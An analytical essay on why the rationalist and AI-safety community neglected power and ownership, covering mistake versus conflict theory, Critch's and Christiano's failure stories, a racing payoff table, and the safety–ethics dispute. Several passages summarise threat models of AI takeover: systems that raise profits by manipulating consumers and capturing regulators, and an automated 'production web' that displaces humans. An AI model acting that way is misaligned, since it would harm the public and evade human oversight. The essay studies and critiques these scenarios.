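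The other comments provide some of the more direct evidence. One reader liked Critch's argument but advised him to write "bargaining dynamics", because the phrase "power dynamics" would "correctly" lead many people to dismiss the post without reading the details. This is close to an admission that LessWrong readers screened out the analysis of power. But the reader's objection concerned method rather than partisanship. The reader thought that power, as political scientists use the term, might have some statistical value but did not help in building models whose working parts one can trace. Someone replied that such models explain power poorly because power partly depends on itself: people obey a ruler who has power, and the ruler has power because people obey. A community that strongly prefers precise models could therefore neglect political science even if it had no fear of politics.

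Two further comments count against a general aversion to politics. One reader, who suspected they were part of the resistance Critch described, said they disagreed with him about particular arguments and that an aversion to political thinking did not easily explain the disagreement. Another noted that posts about voting theory were popular on LessWrong although they were explicitly political.

### Mistake theory and conflict theory

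Another commenter on Critch's post attributed the weakness to a general outlook, in which rationalists and effective altruists leaned "very strongly" towards mistake theory and away from conflict theory. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had popularised these terms in *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), crediting a reader of his blog with the distinction. The EA Forum's *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory* relates it to an older contrast in sociology between conflict theory and structural functionalism, which explains institutions by what they contribute to society.

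In Alexander's description, mistake theorists treat politics like medicine. The state is ill, and everyone is a doctor arguing over the diagnosis. They therefore value evidence, open debate and expertise, and distrust passion. Conflict theorists treat politics like a war between groups with different interests, and think debate has at best a minor role. An employee can debate a pay rise with the boss, for example, but both know they are on opposite sides and that the result will depend mostly on how much power each has.

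Mistake theorists and conflict theorists also disagree about remedies. Mistake theorists would like informed experts to make policy without interference from voters who misunderstand it. Conflict theorists reply that powerful people would bribe the experts or ensure that nobody acted on their advice. If an AI company releases a dangerous product, a mistake theorist will first suspect that its managers misjudged the danger, whereas a conflict theorist will first ask whether the managers profit from the product while other people bear the risk.

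Alexander admitted that he was simplifying massively. He called his blog a home of "hard" mistake theory, the view that political questions are complicated and that intelligent people get them wrong. He had previously treated conflict theorists as if they had made an elementary error, and he now wrote, "This was wrong of me." He still thought mistake theory was probably more helpful in general, but said he was less sure than before.

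Alexander's critics questioned whether conflict theory and mistake theory are alternatives. In *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), he quoted one who said that people have an excellent reason not to be mistake theorists when a powerful body with its own interests controls what the experts say. Another discussed the original essay's example of a scientist whom the rich pay to give misleading presentations. This critic wrote that even the crudest conflict theorist believes the scientist's audience is mistaken and could be persuaded by reasoned argument.

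Mistake theory can also include the study of conflicting interests. Alexander's essay begins with a magazine's complaint that socialists never mention "rent-seeking" or the "principal-agent problem", and he treats the complaint as typical of mistake theory. Both terms describe conflicts of interest. Rent-seeking means using political influence to gain income at other people's expense, and a principal-agent problem arises when someone hired to act for another person has different aims. Economists study both calmly and with mathematics. A community that prefers mistake theory could do the same, so the preference alone cannot explain why it neglected such work.

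Avoiding partisan argument could still affect which explanations people take seriously. In a later essay, *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist*, Alexander argued that material self-interest explains surprisingly little of politics. A rich person who wants a tax cut gains almost nothing by campaigning for it, because one more campaigner among a million hardly changes the result. His example was a 2017 limit on an American tax deduction, which he estimated cost many high earners in Democratic states about 5 per cent of their salary but which provoked very little protest. He thought people mostly support positions that make them feel good about themselves.

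Alexander made an exception for anyone powerful enough to change the outcome alone, and suggested Musk as a possible example. The exception largely applies to AI, because a few companies could gain enormously from a favourable law and each is big enough to profit from its own lobbying. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that ordinary voters follow their financial interests, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI companies do.

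The commenter on Critch's post believed that both theories can serve as emotional defences. Mistake theorists try to solve everything through dialogue to avoid facing that some people cannot be reasoned with, however good one's intentions. Conflict theorists avoid facing that those who hurt them often have understandable reasons and may be suffering too. If this is right, mistake theorists have a motive to underestimate power, since they might otherwise have to accept that some disputes end only when one side wins.

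Another reader was surprised by this, and pointed out that the community's best-known thought experiment is about a huge imbalance of power. An AI told to make paperclips becomes so capable that it turns everything into paperclips, including people. The example shows that rationalists were willing to imagine domination. But the AI has the power and its makers have only made a mistake, so the story fits mistake theory well and involves no conflict between groups of people. The suggestion about emotional defences remains a guess about psychology, without evidence from surveys or experiments.

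### Ngo on criticism of AI companies

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, argued in the second post of *What just happened?* (August 2026) that alignment researchers had helped three leading companies advance AI while believing, or saying, that they were making it safer. He blamed the community's failure to stop this partly on its "strong charitability/mistake theory norms" and partly on its members' extreme fear of criticising powerful people in public. As a result, nobody established openly who was deceiving themselves and who was lying.

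Ngo's best evidence comes from his own experience. At OpenAI he heard Altman argue that faster progress on algorithms would be safer, because it would reduce the danger of a sudden leap once somebody made full use of the available computing power. Ngo thought the argument was sincere until he learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to that computing power. While writing in 2026, Ngo reread one of the few old posts that had discussed the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He found that he had strongly downvoted it at the time, probably because he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI.

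This case is more concrete than anything in the exchange between Critch and Christiano, since a named reader made a discussion of corporate power less visible and later explained why. But the reason he gives is fear of offending a powerful company, not a belief that politics damages reasoning. He also says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. In the comments, a member of the research group ACS also stressed incentives, saying the group had kept quiet about ideas that might have advanced AI, received almost no credit for it, and struggled to keep staff and find funding. Another reply, *Pragmatisation the way forward* (2026), blamed political naivety and a refusal to deal with real power, but gave no examples of research that the refusal had prevented.

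An episode from the same year shows how hard it can be to separate partisan opinion from the study of power. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo reported that Resolution, an alignment research organisation, had offered him a job and then withdrawn the offer because its leaders feared that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire other researchers. He had just told them about a politics course he wanted to run, which would cover racial differences in IQ among other topics. According to Ngo, Geoffrey Irving, who took part in the decision, was more worried about Ngo's tweets than about the course, and said he would have done the same over comparable left-wing views. A critic in the comments called some of Ngo's attitudes "very distasteful" and thought Resolution was right to be scared.

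Ngo had told Resolution that his political interests helped his work on AI. He argued that colonialism is probably the best example of more capable groups disempowering less capable ones, and that discussions of AI risk would be less vague if people were less afraid to analyse historical struggles for power honestly. By his own account, however, he lost the job because of his opinions on current controversies. Other safety researchers have published on power without voicing such opinions. Ngo mentioned Daniel Kokotajlo's writing on the Spanish conquistadors as precedents for an AI takeover. Stephen Casper's Alignment Forum post *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* opens by quoting a call for readers to ask how AI "shifts power".

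## Which economic arguments the community made and which it left out

Rationalists and researchers close to them wrote a great deal about markets, competition and bad incentives between 2008 and 2021, so they did not avoid economic argument altogether. A more plausible criticism is that they mostly treated economic harm as a failure of coordination, in which everybody loses from a situation nobody wanted, and seldom asked who owned the firms, who set the rules or who gained. Six works from those years allow a rough test of this criticism. They are too few to show how often the whole community raised such questions, but later writers on AI risk drew heavily on several of them.

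### Growth, competition and broken institutions

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about how fast AI would grow. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could improve its own design might quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, an event nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells it, Hanson thought various people would improve various technologies over decades or centuries, with each invention helping others make the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. MIRI published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013.

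The economic question was how innovations spread. If inventors can copy, buy and build on one another's work, no single project gets far ahead. A post on Econlib, an economics site, agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would arrive in "a gradual and decentralized manner", without a dramatic advantage for whoever was first. The debate therefore had consequences for who would hold power, but mainly through the speed of growth. LessWrong's page on the debate lists sudden takeoff, brain emulation, self-improvement and the need for a theory of Friendly AI as its subjects, but not ownership of the machines.

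Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) covers competition of every kind. Alexander took the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for traps in which competitors can gain an edge by giving up something valuable. Those who give it up prosper, and the others have to follow or disappear. In the end everyone is in roughly the same relative position as before, but without the valuable thing. His fourteen examples include rats that stop making art when their island gets crowded, and countries that spend heavily on missiles they never use. The fifth example is capitalism, where a factory owner might like to pay his sweatshop workers more, but rivals would undercut his prices and he would go bankrupt.

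The owner and the workers in that example want the same thing, and only competition prevents it. This fairly describes an industry with many small firms and thin profits, but an owner with few rivals and large profits can choose what to pay, so it matters who the owner is. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, questioned Alexander's apparent assumption that people are completely selfish, and suggested that even 95 per cent selfishness would leave much more room for hope.

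Alexander came closest to political economy when he discussed corporate welfare, meaning government subsidies to companies. He briefly described how wealth buys policy. Officials need corporate donations to win elections, or think they do, so anyone who cuts the subsidies may lose to a rival who keeps them. But he also wrote that, from a god's-eye view, everyone knows the best solution is to end the subsidies. The companies that receive them presumably disagree. He considered an argument for monarchy, that a king who has permanently won every competition is free of such incentives. Readers objected that a king depends on generals and officials and has to keep them loyal.

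In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky tried to explain why institutions keep failing in ways that informed people can see. He sorted the causes into three groups. Decision-makers may gain little by doing the right thing. People who know about a problem may have no way to make others trust them. Or a system may be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where no one can do better by changing alone, though everyone would be better off if they changed together.

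Yudkowsky did name real institutions. The book's first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, discusses whether an amateur could justifiably conclude that the Bank of Japan was making a serious mistake. Another chapter is about American hospitals that fed newborns intravenously with a soybean-oil formula that damaged their livers. A safer fish-oil formula existed, but selling it across state lines was illegal for years.

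He wrote much of that chapter as a conversation. Simplicio, a student who has never taken an economics course, blames cowards, psychopaths and a "medical-industrial complex" that profits from killing babies. Cecie, a cynical economist, replies to his first outburst that no such hypothesis is needed and explains the failure by incentives and missing information. The dialogue presents the idea that someone profits from a broken system as a beginner's mistake. Yudkowsky had a point, because calling people wicked rarely explains why a system stays broken. But only one manufacturer had American approval to supply the fat in the formula, and when it left the market the babies got no fat for a year or two. An economist would ordinarily ask who gained from rules that left a single supplier, and can do so without assuming that anyone was a psychopath.

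### Three accounts of AI and the economy

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is about the difference between what people want and what they can measure. Profit is a rough measure of the value a company provides, as the number of complaints is of how well the police do their job. Christiano argued that machine learning will make it much easier to improve such measures, by testing huge numbers of strategies, but will help less with achieving the goals they stand for. Eventually, he wrote, companies will raise their profits mostly by manipulating consumers, "capturing regulators", extortion and theft.

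Christiano also mentioned owners, but as victims. He wrote that investors will "own" shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is affecting the world, and that states that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. He was willing to discuss corporate power, and compared the early stages to corporate lobbying against the public interest. He was much less specific about differences among people. He expected people to get richer for a while but didn't say which people, or whether those who did best would defend the system against everyone else.

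Of the six works, the essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, published in the same year, refers most directly to the division between capital and labour. They wrote that the structural effects of AI could include monopolistic markets, if the technology favours big companies, and the displacement of workers, if it makes replacing labour with capital more attractive. But they gave these effects one sentence and spent longer on nuclear deterrence, cyber operations and the Uber crash. They wrote that the biggest obstacle to regulation within a country is usually regulators' lack of resources and competence, but didn't consider that companies might lobby to keep regulators weak.

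Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted historians and social scientists to join the field, because many of them study how bad outcomes such as climate change, segregation and war can arise without anyone intending them. Segregation is an odd example because American legislators wrote it into law with the support of many white voters, though individual choices about where to live can also produce some of it unintentionally.

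Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) contains the most detailed economic story of the six. In it, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that automate less fall behind. Largely automated firms in construction, materials and manufacturing increasingly trade with one another, until this "production web" can run without human input. It eventually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

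Critch told several versions of the story. In one, managers lose their jobs first, in another engineers do, and in a third the banks automate themselves to keep up. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce pushes events in one direction, whoever takes each step. He compared such a process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, so changing the whole group's plans can be easier than keeping one member away.

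States and laws play a large part in Critch's story. Some countries loosen their rules to attract production companies, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. The courts offer little help because antitrust policy uses the consumer welfare standard, under which it is hard to show harm when goods are cheap and plentiful. Workers and consumers have little to complain about until late in the story. Workers replaced by machines leave with "very generous retirement packages", and in a faster version many homeowners receive free cars and yachts to discourage them from pushing for regulation. These assumptions help Critch make his point, since people die out despite being well paid, but they also remove any conflict over who gets paid.

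A critic in the comments asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would try to maximise production. In a related exchange about investment, a commenter said that even maximally efficient investment doesn't determine what society does with the proceeds. Critch answered that entities with no plan except to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that want something else. If he is right, owners' wishes matter little when competition is strong enough.

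Critch counted *Meditations on Moloch*, *Inadequate Equilibria* and the idea of structural risk among earlier successes of this kind of thinking. He still worried that scholars in the humanities and social sciences were discovering most of these processes, while people doing technical work on existential risk paid them too little attention.

### A race between two firms that prefer caution

Coordination can fail even when nobody wants a bad result. In this example, two firms are developing the same AI product, and each can test it carefully or race to release it. The invented numbers are what each firm expects to earn.

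| | Firm B is careful | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| **Firm A races** | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

If B is careful, A earns 3 by being careful too, but 5 by racing and taking the market. If B races, A earns nothing by being careful and 1 by racing. A earns more by racing either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both were careful.

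A fine of 3 for racing would solve the problem. A firm that raced would then earn 2 against a careful rival and lose 2 against another racer, so it would do better to be careful in either case. Both firms should welcome the fine, because it would raise each one's earnings from 1 to 3. Real competition may not work this way, and Critch noted policy research showing that companies and countries have sometimes raced towards higher standards.

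The table does not show who owns the firms, and that can change the result. An investor who owned both would look at their combined earnings, which are 6 if both are careful, 5 if one races and 2 if both do. The investor would tell both to be careful, although the technology and the market are the same as before. (A single owner might also raise prices, which is one reason governments restrict monopolies.)

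The table also leaves out losses to people outside the firms. Suppose that when both firms race, each makes a profit of 4 and pays 3 in compensation to people harmed by its rushed product, leaving the 1 shown in the table. If the government abolishes the duty to pay, each firm keeps its 4, which is more than the 3 it would earn if both were careful, and the public bears a loss of 6. The combined total for the firms and the public is still 2, but the firms no longer have a coordination problem, because they would choose to race even if they could sign a binding agreement to be careful.

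Firms that pay for the harm they cause need a government only to help them keep a promise they would like to keep. Firms that don't would each lose 1 if a fine made them careful, so they have a reason to oppose the fine. The public would gain 6, but if millions of people share that gain, few of them have much reason to organise, while each firm knows exactly what it stands to lose. The table treats the rules as fixed, so it cannot show this contest over who sets them.

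### The 2015 dispute over systemic change

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan had made a similar criticism of effective altruism in 2015 in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her review of *Doing Good Better* by William MacAskill, one of the movement's leaders. She wrote that MacAskill did not address the deep sources of global misery, including international finance, debt, war and the exploitation of labour. In her view effective altruism did not try to understand power "except to better align itself with it".

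Srinivasan blamed effective altruists' method, which asks how much good one more donor or doctor would do if everyone else carried on as usual. That makes the individual, rather than the community, class or state, the subject of moral thinking. MacAskill had estimated that a particular student's attempt to enter Parliament was worth £8 million in expected value, but Srinivasan doubted that anyone could make such an estimate for an anti-capitalist revolutionary. She conceded that an effective altruist could in principle support radical causes, much as Friedrich Engels worked at a Manchester mill to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Capital*.

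The EA Forum's *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* called the review some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time and urged members to learn from it. Several effective altruist leaders had said they entirely favoured systemic change, but Alexander, who was not affiliated with the organised movement, was more worried about it.

*Beware Systemic Change* (2015) distinguished problems of "man versus nature", such as disease, from those of "man versus man", such as the minimum wage. Almost everyone wants the sick to get well, but many people oppose a higher minimum wage, and a campaign to raise it has to defeat them. If some effective altruists raise $10 million for the Democrats and others raise $10 million for the Republicans, neither party gains an advantage, and the $20 million can't be spent on the sick.

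Alexander put this argument into a dialogue. Alice replies that effective altruists would mostly support the same side, and could limit themselves to the issues they were surest about. Bob answers that intelligent, well-meaning people have been badly wrong before, for instance about Stalin and eugenics. He also uses Engels as an example, but draws the opposite lesson from Srinivasan's, saying that Engels spent his money brilliantly and the result was mass murder. Alexander also worried about recruitment. He noted that only 7 per cent of Americans fully supported open borders, so a movement known for that policy would put off many people who might have bought mosquito nets. He later added a note saying that he was no longer sure he agreed with the dialogue, and that other considerations might outweigh this risk.

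Most of these are arguments against spending money on one side of a conflict, and they don't apply to research on who gains from an existing arrangement. In his 2021 reply to Critch, Christiano distinguished thinking about conflict from trying to shift the balance of power, which leaves room for such research. If intelligent people often support the wrong side, they have more reason to study power before acting. The worry about recruitment does apply to some extent, since a study concluding that AI companies enrich their owners at workers' expense might also put off potential members.

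Alexander grouped AI risk with disease, as a cause that some people found silly but were happy to let others work on. This grouping doesn't account for companies with a financial reason to resist safety measures. He also said that corporate welfare survived because too few people paid attention and organised against it. That explanation leaves out the people who benefit, although a year earlier he had pointed to officials' dependence on corporate donors.

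Critics on the left continued to make this charge. *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, reported that left-wing activists associated the movement's moral theory with "depoliticising tendencies". *Defective Altruism* (2022), in *Current Affairs*, said that "Socialism is the most effective altruism." That will persuade few people who are not already socialists, but one can study ownership without being a socialist.

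### Coordination failure and ownership

The narrower criticism is largely correct for these six works. Alexander did describe officials' need for corporate donors, Christiano mentioned regulatory capture, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe named monopoly and the displacement of labour, but none of the three works made the division of gains central to its argument. It is fairer to say that the community seldom focused on the division of gains than that it never did, because LessWrong published such work elsewhere, including the review of *The Captured Economy* and the post on extreme power concentration.

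People who worry about extinction have a good reason to give distribution less attention. Extinction would kill the rich too, and in both Christiano's and Critch's stories the owners eventually lose control along with everyone else. An argument that blames no party can also appeal to people who disagree about politics. But the owners may profit for years before they lose control, and somebody would have to stop the process during those years. A researcher who leaves out these profits will probably underestimate how hard the owners would resist.

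These works are weak evidence that LessWrong's rules caused the omission. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias before LessWrong existed, Alexander wrote on his own blog, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe published in *Lawfare*, a national security outlet. LessWrong's moderators had no say over any of these works, but all three give much more attention to competition than to ownership.

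## Why AI safety and AI ethics came to mistrust each other

Safety researchers who paid little attention to ownership could have borrowed an analysis of it from sociotechnical AI ethics, which routinely studies power and labour. But by late 2022, many people in the two fields thought badly of each other. That November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year at OpenAI working on safety, gave a talk in Texas. He joked that a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) considered the joke overstated but truer than one might wish. Häggström is a mathematician who has taught AI ethics but sympathises more with the safety side.

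In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2023, revised 2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas catalogue the complaints on each side. They describe two stereotypes, which they call Ethics and Alignment, and argue that many people fit neither. They drew heavily on the press, blogs and social media, and withheld some references to protect individuals. Their catalogue shows which complaints people made, but not how many people made them.

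### Complaints from AI ethics

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction takes attention, money and talent away from people AI already harms, for instance through biased hiring software or surveillance. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until someone deals with a speculative future danger.

Ethics researchers also doubt that the people who worry most about extinction can speak for humanity. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that safety researchers are mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, who consider their priorities impartial and overlook social questions that others find urgent. The linguist Emily Bender suggested that elites focus on extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else on the planet suffers first. A group's background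 can affect which dangers it thinks of, although it does not settle whether those dangers are real. Critch, himself a member of the safety community, had suspected a similar blind spot.

The charge of conflict of interest is that AI companies gain from warnings about their own products. A company that says its product might end the world also advertises how powerful the product is, which helps it attract investors and staff. The warnings may also bring rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and draw attention away from copyright and surveillance. *AI and the falling sky* similarly warns of conflicts of interest when technology leaders direct public debate on ethics. Bristow and colleagues add that academics who discuss extinction in good faith can unintentionally help these companies. Safety writers had seldom produced this kind of analysis of political and economic interests.

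Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that tobacco and energy executives played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. But a company might welcome rules about future systems because those rules would not restrict its current ones.

### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It gained more than 30,000 signatures. In the letter, FLI asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs" and wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). The letter was therefore partly about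 who should have power over AI, a question ethics researchers had been asking for years.

The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. Within days, all four objected to the letter in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and had proposed similar measures themselves. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, and they wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

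The four also objected to the letter's publisher, FLI. They called it a longtermist organisation, meaning one that gives great moral weight to the far future, and associated it with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" colonising space. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and benefited FLI's supporters. She called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Elon Musk had signed the letter, and his foundation was a major donor to FLI.

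Two months later, more than 350 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Anyone who suspected that talk of extinction served AI companies could now point to the signatures of the companies' chief executives. In June, an editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* examines, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Another critic, Meredith Whittaker, called existential risk from AI a "ghost story".

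When journalists began to write about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, Bender called the framing ahistorical in an essay that OODA Loop reposted. The two communities had mostly grown up apart, whereas "schism" suggests that a single community had split. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. They trace AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems of control, which a community worried about existential risk later took up.

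### The TESCREAL critique

In 2023, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the suspicion of longtermists to a wider group of movements, which they called TESCREAL. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, the acronym stands for "Transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalist ideology, Effective Altruism, and Longtermism". The movements overlap and are mostly optimistic about what technology could do for humanity. Transhumanists, for example, want to use it to give people much longer lives or new senses. Since the list includes rationalism, the critique applies directly to the community around LessWrong.

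Many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task. Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind this goal are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the language of "safety" helps their builders evade accountability. They urge researchers to work instead on systems with defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols. People who reject their account of the history can still accept this advice, and those who fear an uncontrollable AGI have reason to favour it.

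Torres distrusts even the safety researchers who want to slow AI down. As Häggström explains the argument, these researchers will join the race to superintelligence once they think they have solved alignment. Häggström found some support for this. The heads of the three leading labs professed concern about safety while racing ahead, and until about 2022 safety researchers mostly avoided talking about slowing down because they feared seeming Luddite.

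Häggström accused Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton deceptively. Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had said that the possible replacement of humans by a smarter intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Gebru and Torres left out the rest of his sentence, in which he said that bias and discrimination were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently".

Safety researchers, like ethicists, said the other side treated them unfairly. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers complained that the acronym TESCREAL merges distinct ideas, and argued that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. Even its proponents acknowledge that they do not know how many AI developers hold these beliefs. An idea's origins can be a reason to distrust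 the people who promote it, but they are poor evidence about whether an AI system could escape control. The TESCREAL critique also came too late to explain what rationalists left out of their economic writing between 2008 and 2021.

### Complaints from AI safety

Häggström mainly complains that ethicists dismiss existential risk without saying what is wrong with the arguments for it. He thinks that when they do offer counterarguments, these tend to fail. He cites his October 2023 panel debate with the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum as an example.

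Häggström also suggested psychological reasons for dismissing the risk. In a different debate that June, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had called it "just science fiction". Häggström thought that speakers who routinely open their talks with such dismissals, sometimes mentioning the *Terminator* films, may eventually convince themselves that the danger is silly. He added that people in 1920 would also have called a moon landing in 1969 science fiction. He suggested that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may also find it hard to make sense of a danger that kills everyone. He called this the most speculative part of his essay. It has the same weakness as the TESCREAL critique, because explaining why opponents hold a belief does not show that the belief is false.

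The complaint that critics dismissed existential risk "without argument" is also too strong. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and computer chips. In the article's view, it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many chances to stop before they built one. Swoboda and colleagues reject this because they think a superintelligence could probably get resources without human help. They also make a fairer version of the complaint, which is that critics had mostly made their case in the media and hardly ever in academic publications.

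Another complaint is that ethicists assume AI will stay roughly as it is. A LessWrong commenter with a background in social science thought this explained most of the friction. Ethicists study AI as companies use it today, while LessWrong readers see today's AI as a brief stage before something far more dangerous. To those readers, ethicists seem to be working on small problems while a much larger one approaches. Some critics reinforced this impression by calling language models "spicy autocorrect", a description that is hard to defend now that models have improved. But a study of surveillance or badly paid data workers can be correct no matter how capable AI becomes.

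Roytburg and Miller describe a third objection, which they call the Scoping Argument: engineers find it hard to turn a critique of a whole social system into a change to a model. A call for "justice" or "inclusivity" does not specify what to alter in the training data or the code. This difficulty is real, but legislators and managers can act on recommendations that no engineer could program. DAIR's demand for an end to exploitative labour practices, for example, is reasonably clear to an employer.

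### Which side was more hostile

Häggström had expected to describe a symmetrical quarrel, but when he read the literature he found that calls for the other side to keep quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The exceptions he gives are minor, such as an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky. He says the safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about ethicists' work, only about their insistence that talk of AI safety should stop. An EA Forum commenter had also seen hostility only from ethics towards safety, but was certain that their sample was biased.

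Another commenter replied that ethicists were using words against people who had done real damage. The commenter argued that safety researchers had socialized and worked with the big AI labs, contributed to general-purpose models, and had far more influence over these models than ethicists had. Elsewhere on the forum, somebody pointed out that mainstream AI researchers, anonymous trolls and popular writers close to the community, such as Scott Alexander, also attacked AI ethics, so ethicists could reasonably suspect that safety people were involved in the attacks. One person replied that posts by safety people usually treated fairness research as "somewhere between useless and negligibly positive".

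In the thread about asymmetry, one participant suggested that some of the philosophers who criticised effective altruism wanted funding and status, and probably could not write a trivial computer program. A LessWrong post compared AI safety to the FBI and AI ethics to a mall cop, whose job is to be visible and make shoppers feel good. Its author was annoyed mainly by what people and companies in the technology industry called ethics. Sometimes the only problem was how people spoke to each other. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an earlier version of the paper by Bristow and colleagues, repeats anecdotes about safety people who went to ethics conferences and made researchers feel interrogated by asking why they dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI.

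A later LessWrong exchange bears more directly on the discouragement claim. A member complained of a "distaste/disregard" for research on bias and discrimination, and argued that this research, like experiments in which AI systems cheat at video games, shows that training gives models priorities nobody intended. Another person replied that the public already worried about bias to roughly the right degree, and that the subject could lead into "politically polarized territory", which people might reasonably prefer to avoid. Here someone does give wariness of politics as a reason to leave an AI ethics topic alone, although this is only one person's view.

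A less charitable reply came from a commenter who had found that an early language model always chose the résumé with the white-sounding name, while a much later one would, if prodded, save one Muslim over ten Christians. The commenter wrote that LessWrong "pivoted hard from sarcastically dismissive to very interested" in model bias when the second kind appeared. Nobody seems to have checked this claim by counting posts. There is also a more innocent explanation for such a shift. The later bias seems to have come from the training that developers use to make models behave well, and failures of that training are a central concern of alignment. But if the member who started the exchange was right, the earlier bias should have interested alignment researchers too.

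Häggström is probably right that ethicists made most of the public demands for silence. But people who think a field is useless rarely campaign against it. They just don't read it, so a search for published attacks would miss them.

### Testing the distraction argument

More attention to extinction could either hurt or help work on present harms. Häggström explains that if people have a fixed amount of attention for AI, one concern can grow only at the other's expense. If warnings about extinction make people more interested in AI generally, both can grow. One reason to expect competition, given in the Noema essay, is that institutions have finite attention and people take cues from one another about what deserves it. An EA Forum post gives a reason to expect the opposite, using newspapers as an analogy. Newspapers do not reserve one headline a month for problems with the police, so a story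 about police corruption may replace one about house prices rather than one about police incompetence.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect individuals in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

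Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but it did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All groups in that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

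Häggström also mentions an earlier experiment by Friedrich, with only 82 respondents. Those who answered questions about AI safety first were, if anything, more supportive of policies against AI bias. Both experiments suggest that a few alarming articles are unlikely to make ordinary readers forget about bias.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are much weaker evidence about institutions than about individuals. A survey respondent can rate every risk highly, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

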